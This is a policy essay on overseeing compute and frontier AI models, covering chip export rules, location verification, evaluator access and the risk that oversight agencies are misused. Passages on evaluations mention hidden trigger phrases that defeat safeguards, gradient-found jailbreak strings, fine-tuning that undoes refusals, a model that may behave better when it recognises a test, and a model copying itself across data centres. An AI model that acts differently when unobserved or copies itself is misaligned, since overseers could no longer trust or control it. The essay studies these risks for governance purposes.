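The mildest way to oversee compute is to make developers report large training runs. The agency learns who is training a model and with how much compute. Reporting doesn't give it information about the public or stop any training runs. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and they also proposed protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter because a company that plans to break a rule is unlikely to report itself.

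Identity checks on cloud customers reveal more. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied a rule to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides such companies with "significant" compute. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of the numbers it handles. Linked data centres count together, so three that each provided 5 million units would exceed the threshold.

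To follow this rule, a cloud company must find out who its large customers are and who owns them. Almost no individuals rent 760 H100s, so in practice the check applies only to companies. An earlier rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), similarly allowed sales of certain chips to China only if the buyer screened its remote users.

Nvidia has gone further than the threshold requires. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia now wants full customer lists from "neoclouds", the newer companies that buy its chips and rent them out, and asks how much capacity each customer needs before it allocates any chips. A public agency could ask Nvidia for these lists.

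How the November rule was made is another reason for caution. BIS (2026) stated that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on publication, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. McGarity listed "interim" rules like this one among the ways agencies avoid slow procedure.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks, or another way of detecting smuggling, for advanced chips sent abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of a server company with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*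 (2026), the drafted options are inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it.

Nvidia already has software for locating chips, called Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and communication delays. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a signal reaches a chip and returns within one millisecond, the chip must be within 100 kilometres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method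 is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one building from another, and a chip's location does not show what it is computing.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects more than location data. According to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as a free service and promoted it as a way for customers to manage their chips and monitor the machines' health. It now covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software for export compliance. This is function creep, although Nvidia announced the change openly and preventing smuggling is a good reason for it.

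Remote disabling is the most drastic level. It could stop almost any work a chip was doing, even if it revealed nothing about the chip's user. An official with this power could shut down a data centre hosting a political opponent's campaign as easily as one training a dangerous model.

The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Fund describes this as a prohibition, but the quoted words only rule out reading the Act as requiring a switch. They do not forbid Nvidia to install one or prevent another law from requiring one.

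Critics also worry that criminals or foreign spies could take over whatever mechanism a chip contains. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a backdoor for the government. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw that let others use the backdoor too. A mechanism that only times a chip's replies gives an intruder much less to exploit, but a remote switch would be a valuable target.

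By early December the bill was close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill.

### The least control over compute that would work

A safety overseer can use reports of training runs above a high threshold to identify which companies to test. Enforcing export rules takes somewhat more information, namely which country each chip is in and who owns the very large customers. Neither task requires the names of small customers, so cloud companies could keep those names and release them only under a court order.

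A switch might help in an emergency, for example if a model had copied itself to several data centres. In most cases officials could instead order the operators to shut the model down. An order would take longer, but the operators could refuse it if it were unlawful. Operators beyond the reach of American law could also refuse a lawful order, so a government worried about them has a reason to want the switch.

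If industry keeps the records and does the checks, the government depends on it. Nvidia would both sell the chips and report where they went, a position similar to Boeing's with the FAA. According to Faisal, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia earned money when it first sold those chips.

Government inspectors could reduce this dependence if they arrived without warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House committee's version of the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. An operator who knew the date could move smuggled chips out beforehand. Inspections and checks also take up honest companies' time. An executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin's publication that customers who had already passed screening now faced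 "an entirely new layer of compliance".

### How deep an evaluator must look

Most outside evaluators test a model by sending it questions and reading the answers, which is called black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. They are especially likely to miss rare failures, such as a hidden phrase that makes a model drop its safeguards.

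With white-box access, a tester can also examine the weights and activations, retrain the model and calculate gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in one of the model's numbers would alter its output. Testers can use gradients, instead of guesswork, to find odd strings of characters that push the model towards a forbidden answer. Retraining is useful because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't necessarily remove the dangerous knowledge. Further training on a few harmful examples can undo most of the refusals and reveal the knowledge that remains.

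Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Black-box questions can turn up cases where it does, but a run of balanced answers is weak evidence that it doesn't. With access to the activations, the evaluator can check whether they encode the user as conservative or liberal. If they don't, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. The same technique would also help an official who wanted a chatbot to treat conservatives and liberals differently.

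There is still a good case for starting with black-box access, where an overseer questions a system and examines its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and works regardless of the system's internal design. The paper also warns that overly broad access can harm a company's competitive position or help bad actors exploit the system. Neither point rules out deeper access to the most dangerous models. Charnock and colleagues match the depth of access to the stakes, with black-box tests for minor updates and white-box tests for large jumps in capability.

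Evaluators have had less access than these papers recommend. The EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research (a testing organisation) and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo was also concerned that the model's low rate of deception might be partly due to its ability to recognise a test. A tester who sees only the model's answers will struggle to tell whether it would behave as well when it isn't being observed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that developers still decided how much access outsiders got. CAISI and the British institute had deeper access than most, but access to model internals remained "highly limited".

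### Why a copy is different from a drawing

An overseer can test a model deeply without having its own copy. Casper and colleagues listed the tests that each kind of access makes possible. On their list, testers who can run any calculation on the model through the developer's system, but cannot copy the weights, can perform every attack, inspection and retraining test that unrestricted access allows.

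That restriction matters because a copy of a model is a working product. Somebody with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, whereas somebody with a reactor's drawings still needs steel, uranium, a site and several years before producing any electricity. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, so it would fit on a portable drive or in the memory of a single server with eight of the largest AI chips.

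An agency with such a copy could use it for its own work. If the model could break into computers as well as Mythos 5 can, a copy obtained for inspection would also be a hacking tool. The NSA, for example, could use it to break into foreign computers, which is already part of its work. The agency could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer would have no record of what officials asked the model to do.

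Even querying a model can give an evaluator some of this power. Developers sometimes let testers use "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack. But the developer can see the queries and cut the connection, which it cannot do with a copy on somebody else's server. If the European Commission used its power to make a company turn off its logging, part of this protection would be lost. An independent body could keep the log instead, so neither the company nor the overseer would control it.

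No safety test requires the power to change the model customers use. An evaluator can retrain a separate version on the developer's machines and then delete it. If the results are bad, the overseer can order the developer to fix the problem. It can then publish the order, where that is safe, and test again. An official who could edit the public model directly, or dictate its answers, could influence what hundreds of millions of people read without their noticing.

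### Safeguards that shift power to the company

Most ways of keeping power from an overseer leave that power with the company, so a design that makes the overseer harder to repurpose often makes it easier to capture. This trade-off is sometimes worth making.

An inspector in a secure room on the developer's premises can examine the whole model but cannot remove it. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors do not expect to work for the plants they visit, whereas an AI inspector would use the developer's computers, ask its engineers for help and perhaps hope to join them at several times the salary. Rotating inspectors between companies would reduce their attachment to any one developer, but they would spend longer learning unfamiliar systems and might carry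 one company's secrets to the next.

Secure computing lets an evaluator test a model without visiting the developer. The evaluator writes a test, perhaps using a mock model, and sends it to the developer's system, which runs it on the real model and returns only the results. But Charnock and colleagues report that secure enclaves, which isolate a calculation from the rest of a computer, still require everyone involved to be online at once. Other privacy tools must become more efficient before they can handle very large models reliably. Some results can also reveal details of the model's design, so developers will object to certain tests and somebody will have to settle the disputes. The evaluator must also be sure that the system is running the model the company sells and not a safer version. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights could confirm this if an independent party checked it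 against the model on sale.

Another safeguard is to separate the people who test models from those who can punish companies. Testers would see the internals but have no power to block a release, and enforcers would receive the testers' findings without access to the model. A politician who wanted to use the internals against a company would then need both bodies to cooperate. At present CAISI and BIS both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. If testing and enforcement were separated, enforcers might not understand the findings. The FAA had that problem with MCAS even though flight-test staff and certification engineers worked in the same agency.

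Published criteria make it harder for an overseer to single out a company, because the company's lawyers can compare its treatment with a rival's. The overseer can publish the dangers it tests for, the score that triggers action and the procedure, and still keep the test questions secret so that companies cannot train for them. But it must revise the criteria as models change, and the criteria will soon be out of date if every revision has to go through the process McGarity described.

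An overseer loses little by giving up access it does not need, such as customers' conversations when it tests a new model, or a copy of the model when it can run every test on the developer's machines. It would lose far more by giving up access to the model's internals, because it would then have to rely on the company's account of them. An overseer can rely heavily on a developer's computers if its own staff choose the tests and understand the results. Hiring enough of these staff is expensive, and the EU's unit, with 36 people, is still far short of what it needs.

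### What the FCC did without any data

An overseer could follow all of this advice and still behave like the FCC. Brendan Carr, its chairman, helped get Jimmy Kimmel off the air just by giving a podcast interview, because the stations' owners depended on the commission's approval. The commission had no files on viewers, no access to the networks' computers and no power to edit a programme, so a ranking based on access alone would place it among the least dangerous agencies.

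Limits on access therefore protect people from surveillance and stop an agency from using a model for its own ends, but they do little to limit its leverage over companies. The British institute has fairly deep access to models but almost no leverage over the companies that build them. BIS has a great deal of leverage and needs very little data to use it. Under the November rule, Nvidia needs licences to sell its best chips to many customers in Malaysia and Singapore, and each month of delay costs it sales. Nobody has shown that BIS wanted anything unrelated to security in return for a licence, but an official who did would not need access to any model.

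An overseer's leverage over companies has to be limited in other ways. An overseer that decides only whether models are safe, by a fixed test, has less to bargain with than one that also handles mergers, contracts or export licences. A deadline for its decisions also helps, especially if the company can go ahead when the agency misses it. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it required film censors either to license a film promptly or to go to court and prove that they could ban it.

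Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect American courts to accept approval rules for AI models, partly because such rules can include procedural protections of this kind. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, but not the model's weights. They expect a secrecy rule for AI research, like the AEC's restricted data, to face much more resistance, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the legal status of weights unclear, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

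A deadline also has drawbacks. A reviewer at an AI oversight agency might rush a decision to meet it, as some FDA reviewers seem to have done, and a developer might answer questions slowly and wait for time to run out. The law would therefore have to pause the deadline while the agency waited for documents, but then an official who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more.

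## How much a record of past agencies can tell us

Suppose Congress let CAISI hold back dangerous models. To estimate how likely a later government would be to misuse that power, someone could look at technical-safety regulators, at agencies inside the Commerce Department, or at all bodies whose heads a president can dismiss. CAISI belongs to all three classes, and each probably has a different rate of repurposing.

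The probability that an AI oversight body will behave in a certain way depends on which class of past agencies it is compared with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions. His answer is that a probability always depends on a condition, so the same body could have a 20 per cent chance of behaving in a certain way given that it is a safety regulator, and a 70 per cent chance given that it answers to an intelligence agency. He concedes that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, because somebody still has to choose which figure to act on.

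The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended estimating a probability from the narrowest class of cases that has reliable statistics. That is hard to do for AI oversight bodies. Only one American civilian centre tests frontier models, and a class large enough to give a stable rate would include agencies as different as those that inspect restaurants and those that tap phones.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 to choose reference classes with a formula, Akaike's Information Criterion. It scores how well a set of classes fits the data and adds a penalty for each extra class. According to a University of Kent blog post, this would at least let lawyers choose between classes consistently. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once but cannot solve it for a single case. Governments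 have set up only a handful of AI overseers, so predicting how one will behave is close to predicting a single case.

### A worked example with invented counts

In an invented example, a historian finds repurposing at one of eight safety regulators (12.5 per cent) and six of eight security agencies (75 per cent). Raw rates from so few cases can mislead, because a group of eight with no repurposing would get a rate of zero, as if repurposing were impossible there. A common correction is to add two imaginary agencies to each group, one with repurposing and one without. This changes the rates to 20 per cent for safety regulators and 70 per cent for security agencies.

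For an overseer that resembles both groups, the historian can take a weighted average. If *w* is the weight on security agencies, the estimate is (1 − *w*) × 20% + *w* × 70%. Equal weights give 45%, and a quarter weight on security agencies gives 32.5%. The counts don't determine *w*, so the historian has to judge it from the overseer's features, such as its ability to search users' conversations.

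A second historian reads the same files and decides that two more of the safety regulators were repurposed, which doubles the regulators' rate of repurposing to 4 in 10.

| Weight on security agencies | First historian | Second historian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| One quarter | 32.5% | 47.5% |
| One half | 45% | 55% |
| All | 70% | 70% |

Doubling the weight on security agencies would raise the estimate of 32.5 per cent slightly less than those two verdicts do. How two disputed cases are judged can therefore affect the estimate as much as the choice between safety regulators and security agencies.

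Cheng's method does not settle the matter either. On the first historian's counts, Akaike's criterion gives 19.0 for two separate classes and 23.9 for a single class, and because lower is better, it favours two classes. On the second historian's counts, the scores are 23.6 and 23.9, almost a tie. Even a clear result would show only that the two groups differ, and the historians would still have to decide where an AI overseer belongs.

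The counts also aren't adjusted for how long each agency has existed. The IRS has had more than a century to go wrong, while CAISI has had about three years. A rate per year would be fairer, but calculating one would require its own assumptions.

### Fifty clean years

The NRC had no known case of repurposing from 1975 to 2024. If the chance of a case is *p* in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − *p*)^50. When *p* is 6 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. The NRC's record is therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a risk of about 6 per cent a year, which is a risk of about 46 per cent over a decade (1 − 0.94^10).

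Statisticians can estimate an upper limit on the risk of an event that has not yet occurred by dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. The NRC's real risk may have been close to zero, but 50 years is too short a record to show that.

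The rule requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. The constant probability is harder to defend. NRC commissioners probably lost their job protection in 2026, and other restraints on presidents have weakened too. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares political systems using ratings by thousands of experts. By its measure, legislative constraints on the American executive fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest point in over a century, though elections remained largely unaffected. If those constraints helped keep the NRC's record clean, its next ten years may be riskier than its first fifty.

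The years are not independent either, because the same president holds office for several of them. Nine presidents served between 1975 and 2024. If each in effect decided once whether to misuse the NRC, a record of no misuse is compatible with a risk of up to 28 per cent for each president.

A record may also look clean because cases never became public. If only half of them do, the upper limit doubles to about 12 per cent a year.

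The records of American agencies are not independent, because the agencies share a president, a Congress and a Supreme Court. *Slaughter*, for example, weakened job protection at dozens of them on the same day. Eight regulators with 50 clean years each would supply 400 agency-years, and the rule of three would give a limit of 0.75 per cent a year if those years were independent. Because they are not, the pooled records provide much less evidence than 400 independent years would, and nobody knows how much less.

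### How cases get into the count

The public learned of COINTELPRO through a burglary, and learned the purpose of the Ferguson flight ban from recordings. The number of known abuses therefore depends partly on how good a country's archives, reporters and information laws are, so a secretive government can look better than an open one even if it behaves worse.

People also tend to count the agencies they have heard of. Nobody who fears political control cites the Federal Grain Inspection Service, so its record, good or bad, is missing from the argument. The NRC, FAA and FDA are included because people want AI oversight either to copy them or to avoid copying them. Two of these three have at least one case of repurposing, but that is not a base rate for safety regulators, since nobody picked the three at random. The share also depends on what counts as one agency. If the FAA's certification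 work and its airspace closures are counted separately, the share falls to two out of four.

The people who code the cases bring their own expectations. They may see a misunderstanding in an FDA file but a plot in a similar file from the FBI. Someone who already distrusted the FBI could reasonably classify its Section 702 searches for protesters' names as repurposing rather than function creep. Two people could code every case separately and publish how often they disagreed, which would at least show how much the results depend on who codes the cases.

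Most of the cases are also American, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an agency's type from the effect of the government it serves.

### Fire inspectors and bookshops

Fire and health inspectors offer a way to separate the effect of an agency's type from the effect of the political system it works under. They apply technical standards and keep no files on anyone's politics, so if type mattered most, they should be fairly harmless even in an authoritarian state.

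In January 2008 Russian fire inspectors found 52 violations at the European University at St Petersburg, and a court closed it the next month, shortly before a presidential election. The Forward's *St. Petersburg University Clashes With City Officials* reports that the university had been under scrutiny since it introduced a course on election monitoring, funded by an EU grant of about $1 million. The university's president, Nikolai Vakhtin, said he had no reason to believe the closure was political. The Moscow Times' *European University in St. Pete Shut Down* quotes a local opposition leader who called the violations "just an excuse". Vakhtin's statement is weak evidence, because he needed the inspectors' approval to reopen. But suspicious timing does not prove a motive, so a careful coder would have to record the motive as uncertain.

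The 2013 campaign is a much clearer case of repurposing. Prosecutors, justice officials and tax inspectors visited hundreds of Russian organisations, sometimes with fire and health inspectors. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch reports fines for fire-safety and air-quality violations. Officials told one organisation to prove that its staff had been vaccinated against smallpox, a disease eradicated more than 30 years earlier, and demanded copies of every speech given at another's recent seminars. The Moscow Times (2013) adds that health officials faulted one group for lacking a proper rodent-control plan. President Putin said the inspections were meant to check whether the groups obeyed the law, but that doesn't explain the demand for speeches.

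In Hong Kong, officials have put pressure on independent bookshops that sell political books. VOA's *Plight of Hong Kong's Independent Bookstores Shows City Still Under Close Watch* describes fire officers checking extinguishers, hygiene officers asking about event permits and tax officials looking for hidden income. Mount Zero, a popular shop, closed in March 2024 after anonymous complaints led to weekly inspections. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that it was accused of tiling the pavement outside. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong Authorities Target Booksellers* (2026) reports that at least six shops have faced tax audits since late 2023, and that courts fined another shop, Book Punch, for permit violations over Spanish classes and comedy shows.

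News organisations have had similar trouble. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Tax audits target Hong Kong journalists, news outlets* (2025) describes audits of at least six outlets and about 20 journalists and their families. The city's leader, John Lee, replied that journalists "have no privilege to evade taxes", according to Global Voices' *Hong Kong’s independent media sector is being penalised* (2025).

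Each visit has an innocent explanation. The fire and hygiene departments told VOA that they were answering complaints, and that they had found no violations in the cases they mentioned. When a shop gave away candles to mark the Tiananmen killings, the police and three other departments visited within days. *Police and 3 other Hong Kong govt depts probe store* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023) reports that the hygiene department said it had received two complaints about objects blocking the pavement. VOA also attributes most of the 40 independent bookshop closures since 2020 to poor business.

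The best evidence of a political motive is VOA's report that officials leave alone shops that don't sell sensitive books, since fire risk does not depend on whether a shop sells books about Tiananmen. But this evidence comes mostly from the owners, and nobody has published a full list of the shops inspectors visited.

Hong Kong has since added political control to its hygiene rules. In May 2025 the food hygiene department began adding national-security clauses to restaurant licences. Free Malaysia Today's *HK to toughen national security checks for food, entertainment spots* (2025) reports that the department wrote to thousands of food and entertainment premises. The following month, Lee told hygiene officers to treat national security as "the most important consideration", according to Reuters. RTHK's *Security clauses in all eatery licences by September* (2026) reports that the minister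 in charge expected every restaurant licence to contain the clauses by September 2026 and said officials had found no violations so far. An officer who closes a restaurant under these clauses will be following the rules, just as China's internet regulator follows its rules when it rejects a chatbot.

These cases also show that fixed standards give only limited protection. A fire code contains so many rules that almost everyone breaks one. If a code had 200 rules and each building had a 2 per cent chance of breaking each rule, 98 per cent of buildings would have at least one violation. An official who can choose which buildings to inspect can therefore find a reason to penalise nearly any of them. A long AI safety code would have the same weakness if officials could choose which developers to inspect. Selecting developers at random or on a published timetable would make it harder to single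 one out.

### Does the political system matter more?

Chaudhry's *The Assault on Civil Society* compares laws on non-governmental organisations in nearly every country from 1990 to 2013, counting each country once per year. Registration was burdensome (for example, with vague criteria or long waits) in 30 per cent of democratic country-years and 76 per cent of autocratic ones. Democracies restricted foreign funding in about 2 per cent of country-years, and autocracies in about 14 per cent.

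Those are large differences, though Chaudhry cautions that other factors may explain part of them, and she counted laws rather than inspections. But her theory explains why a government might prefer an inspector to a policeman, since citizens tend to see paperwork as regulation and it angers them less than violence. She also found that governments use paperwork this way more as elections become more competitive, so real elections are not enough to prevent it.

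*The use of tax authorities to target civil society and independent media* (Maslen, 2024) collects tax cases that support the same conclusion. Many come from authoritarian states such as Belarus and Vietnam. But Indian tax officials also searched the BBC's offices, weeks after it broadcast a documentary critical of the prime minister. In the Philippines, the journalist Maria Ressa faced tax charges that she called political, and was acquitted in 2023. Maslen relies mainly on reports by the media and campaign groups, and warns that some of the cases may be legitimate investigations.

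Nord and colleagues found that public administration had become more impartial in 12 of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic. Impartial administration is also among the qualities that most often decline as countries become more autocratic. These patterns are partly true by definition, because their index of liberal democracy includes impartial administration.

Together, these cases are good evidence that a technical job gives an agency little protection once courts and the press can no longer check the government. They do not show that the political system matters more than the agency's type. Campaign groups publish inspections of critics but have no reason to publish the thousands of others, and nobody has made a matching count for fire inspectors in democracies. A proper test would compare several types of agency in each of many countries. Until then, American rates for safety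 regulators or security agencies are most useful for predicting how an American overseer will behave if its government faces roughly the same checks as before.

### When a rare harm outweighs a common one

Even a reliable probability would not settle whether to give an overseer a power, because the possible harms differ in size. Let *q* be the amount by which the power reduces the chance of a serious accident, and *A* the harm such an accident would do. Let *D* be the expected cost of delay, *p* the extra chance of repurposing that the power creates, and *R* the harm from repurposing. The power is worth granting if *qA* − *D* is greater than *pR*. The break-even chance of repurposing is therefore

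*p*\* = (*qA* − *D*) / *R*.

Suppose, using invented figures for one decade, that an accident would do 1,000 units of harm and the power makes it 4 percentage points less likely, a benefit of 40 units. Delay is certain and does 10 units of harm, while repurposing would do 100. The power breaks even when the chance of repurposing is (40 − 10) / 100, or 30 per cent.

If the chance of repurposing is 20 per cent, its expected harm is 20 units, twice that of delay, even though delay is certain and repurposing is unlikely. Granting the power is still better than withholding it, by 10 units. If the chance is 32.5 per cent, the legislature should withhold the power. In the earlier example, the estimate was 20 per cent with no weight on security agencies and 32.5 per cent with a quarter weight on them, so a modest disagreement about how closely AI oversight bodies resemble security agencies is enough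 to reverse the decision.

A cautious legislator might instead use the upper limit from the NRC's clean record, 46 per cent over a decade, and refuse to grant the power. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits can backfire. Here, exaggerating the risk of repurposing means accepting more risk of an accident. They recommend a candid estimate that uses all the available information. If the legislator adds one imaginary bad year and one imaginary good year to the 50 clean ones, as the historian did with agencies, the chance of repurposing over the next decade is about 16 per cent, and the power is worth granting. Adding half a year of each gives about 9 per cent. Both are standard starting points, but the choice between them matters because the record is so short.

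If an official could misuse a model only with the help of both a testing body and an enforcement body, multiplying the upper limits for the two bodies would exaggerate the risk even more than either limit does alone. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this problem.

The formula should include only how much a new power raises the chance of repurposing, because a government without that power may use another. The Commerce Department had no AI statute in June 2026 but used an export law to take Fable offline. If the chance that officials misuse their powers is 15 per cent without the new power and 20 per cent with it, the new power adds 5 percentage points.

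The harms are harder to estimate than the probabilities. Officials who used an overseer to win elections or silence reporters could remove the people who could stop them, so the damage might last for decades. If *R* were 200 instead of 100, the break-even chance would fall from 30 to 15 per cent. If the power made an accident 8 points less likely instead of 4, the break-even chance would rise to 70 per cent, but nobody has measured that reduction for any power over frontier models.
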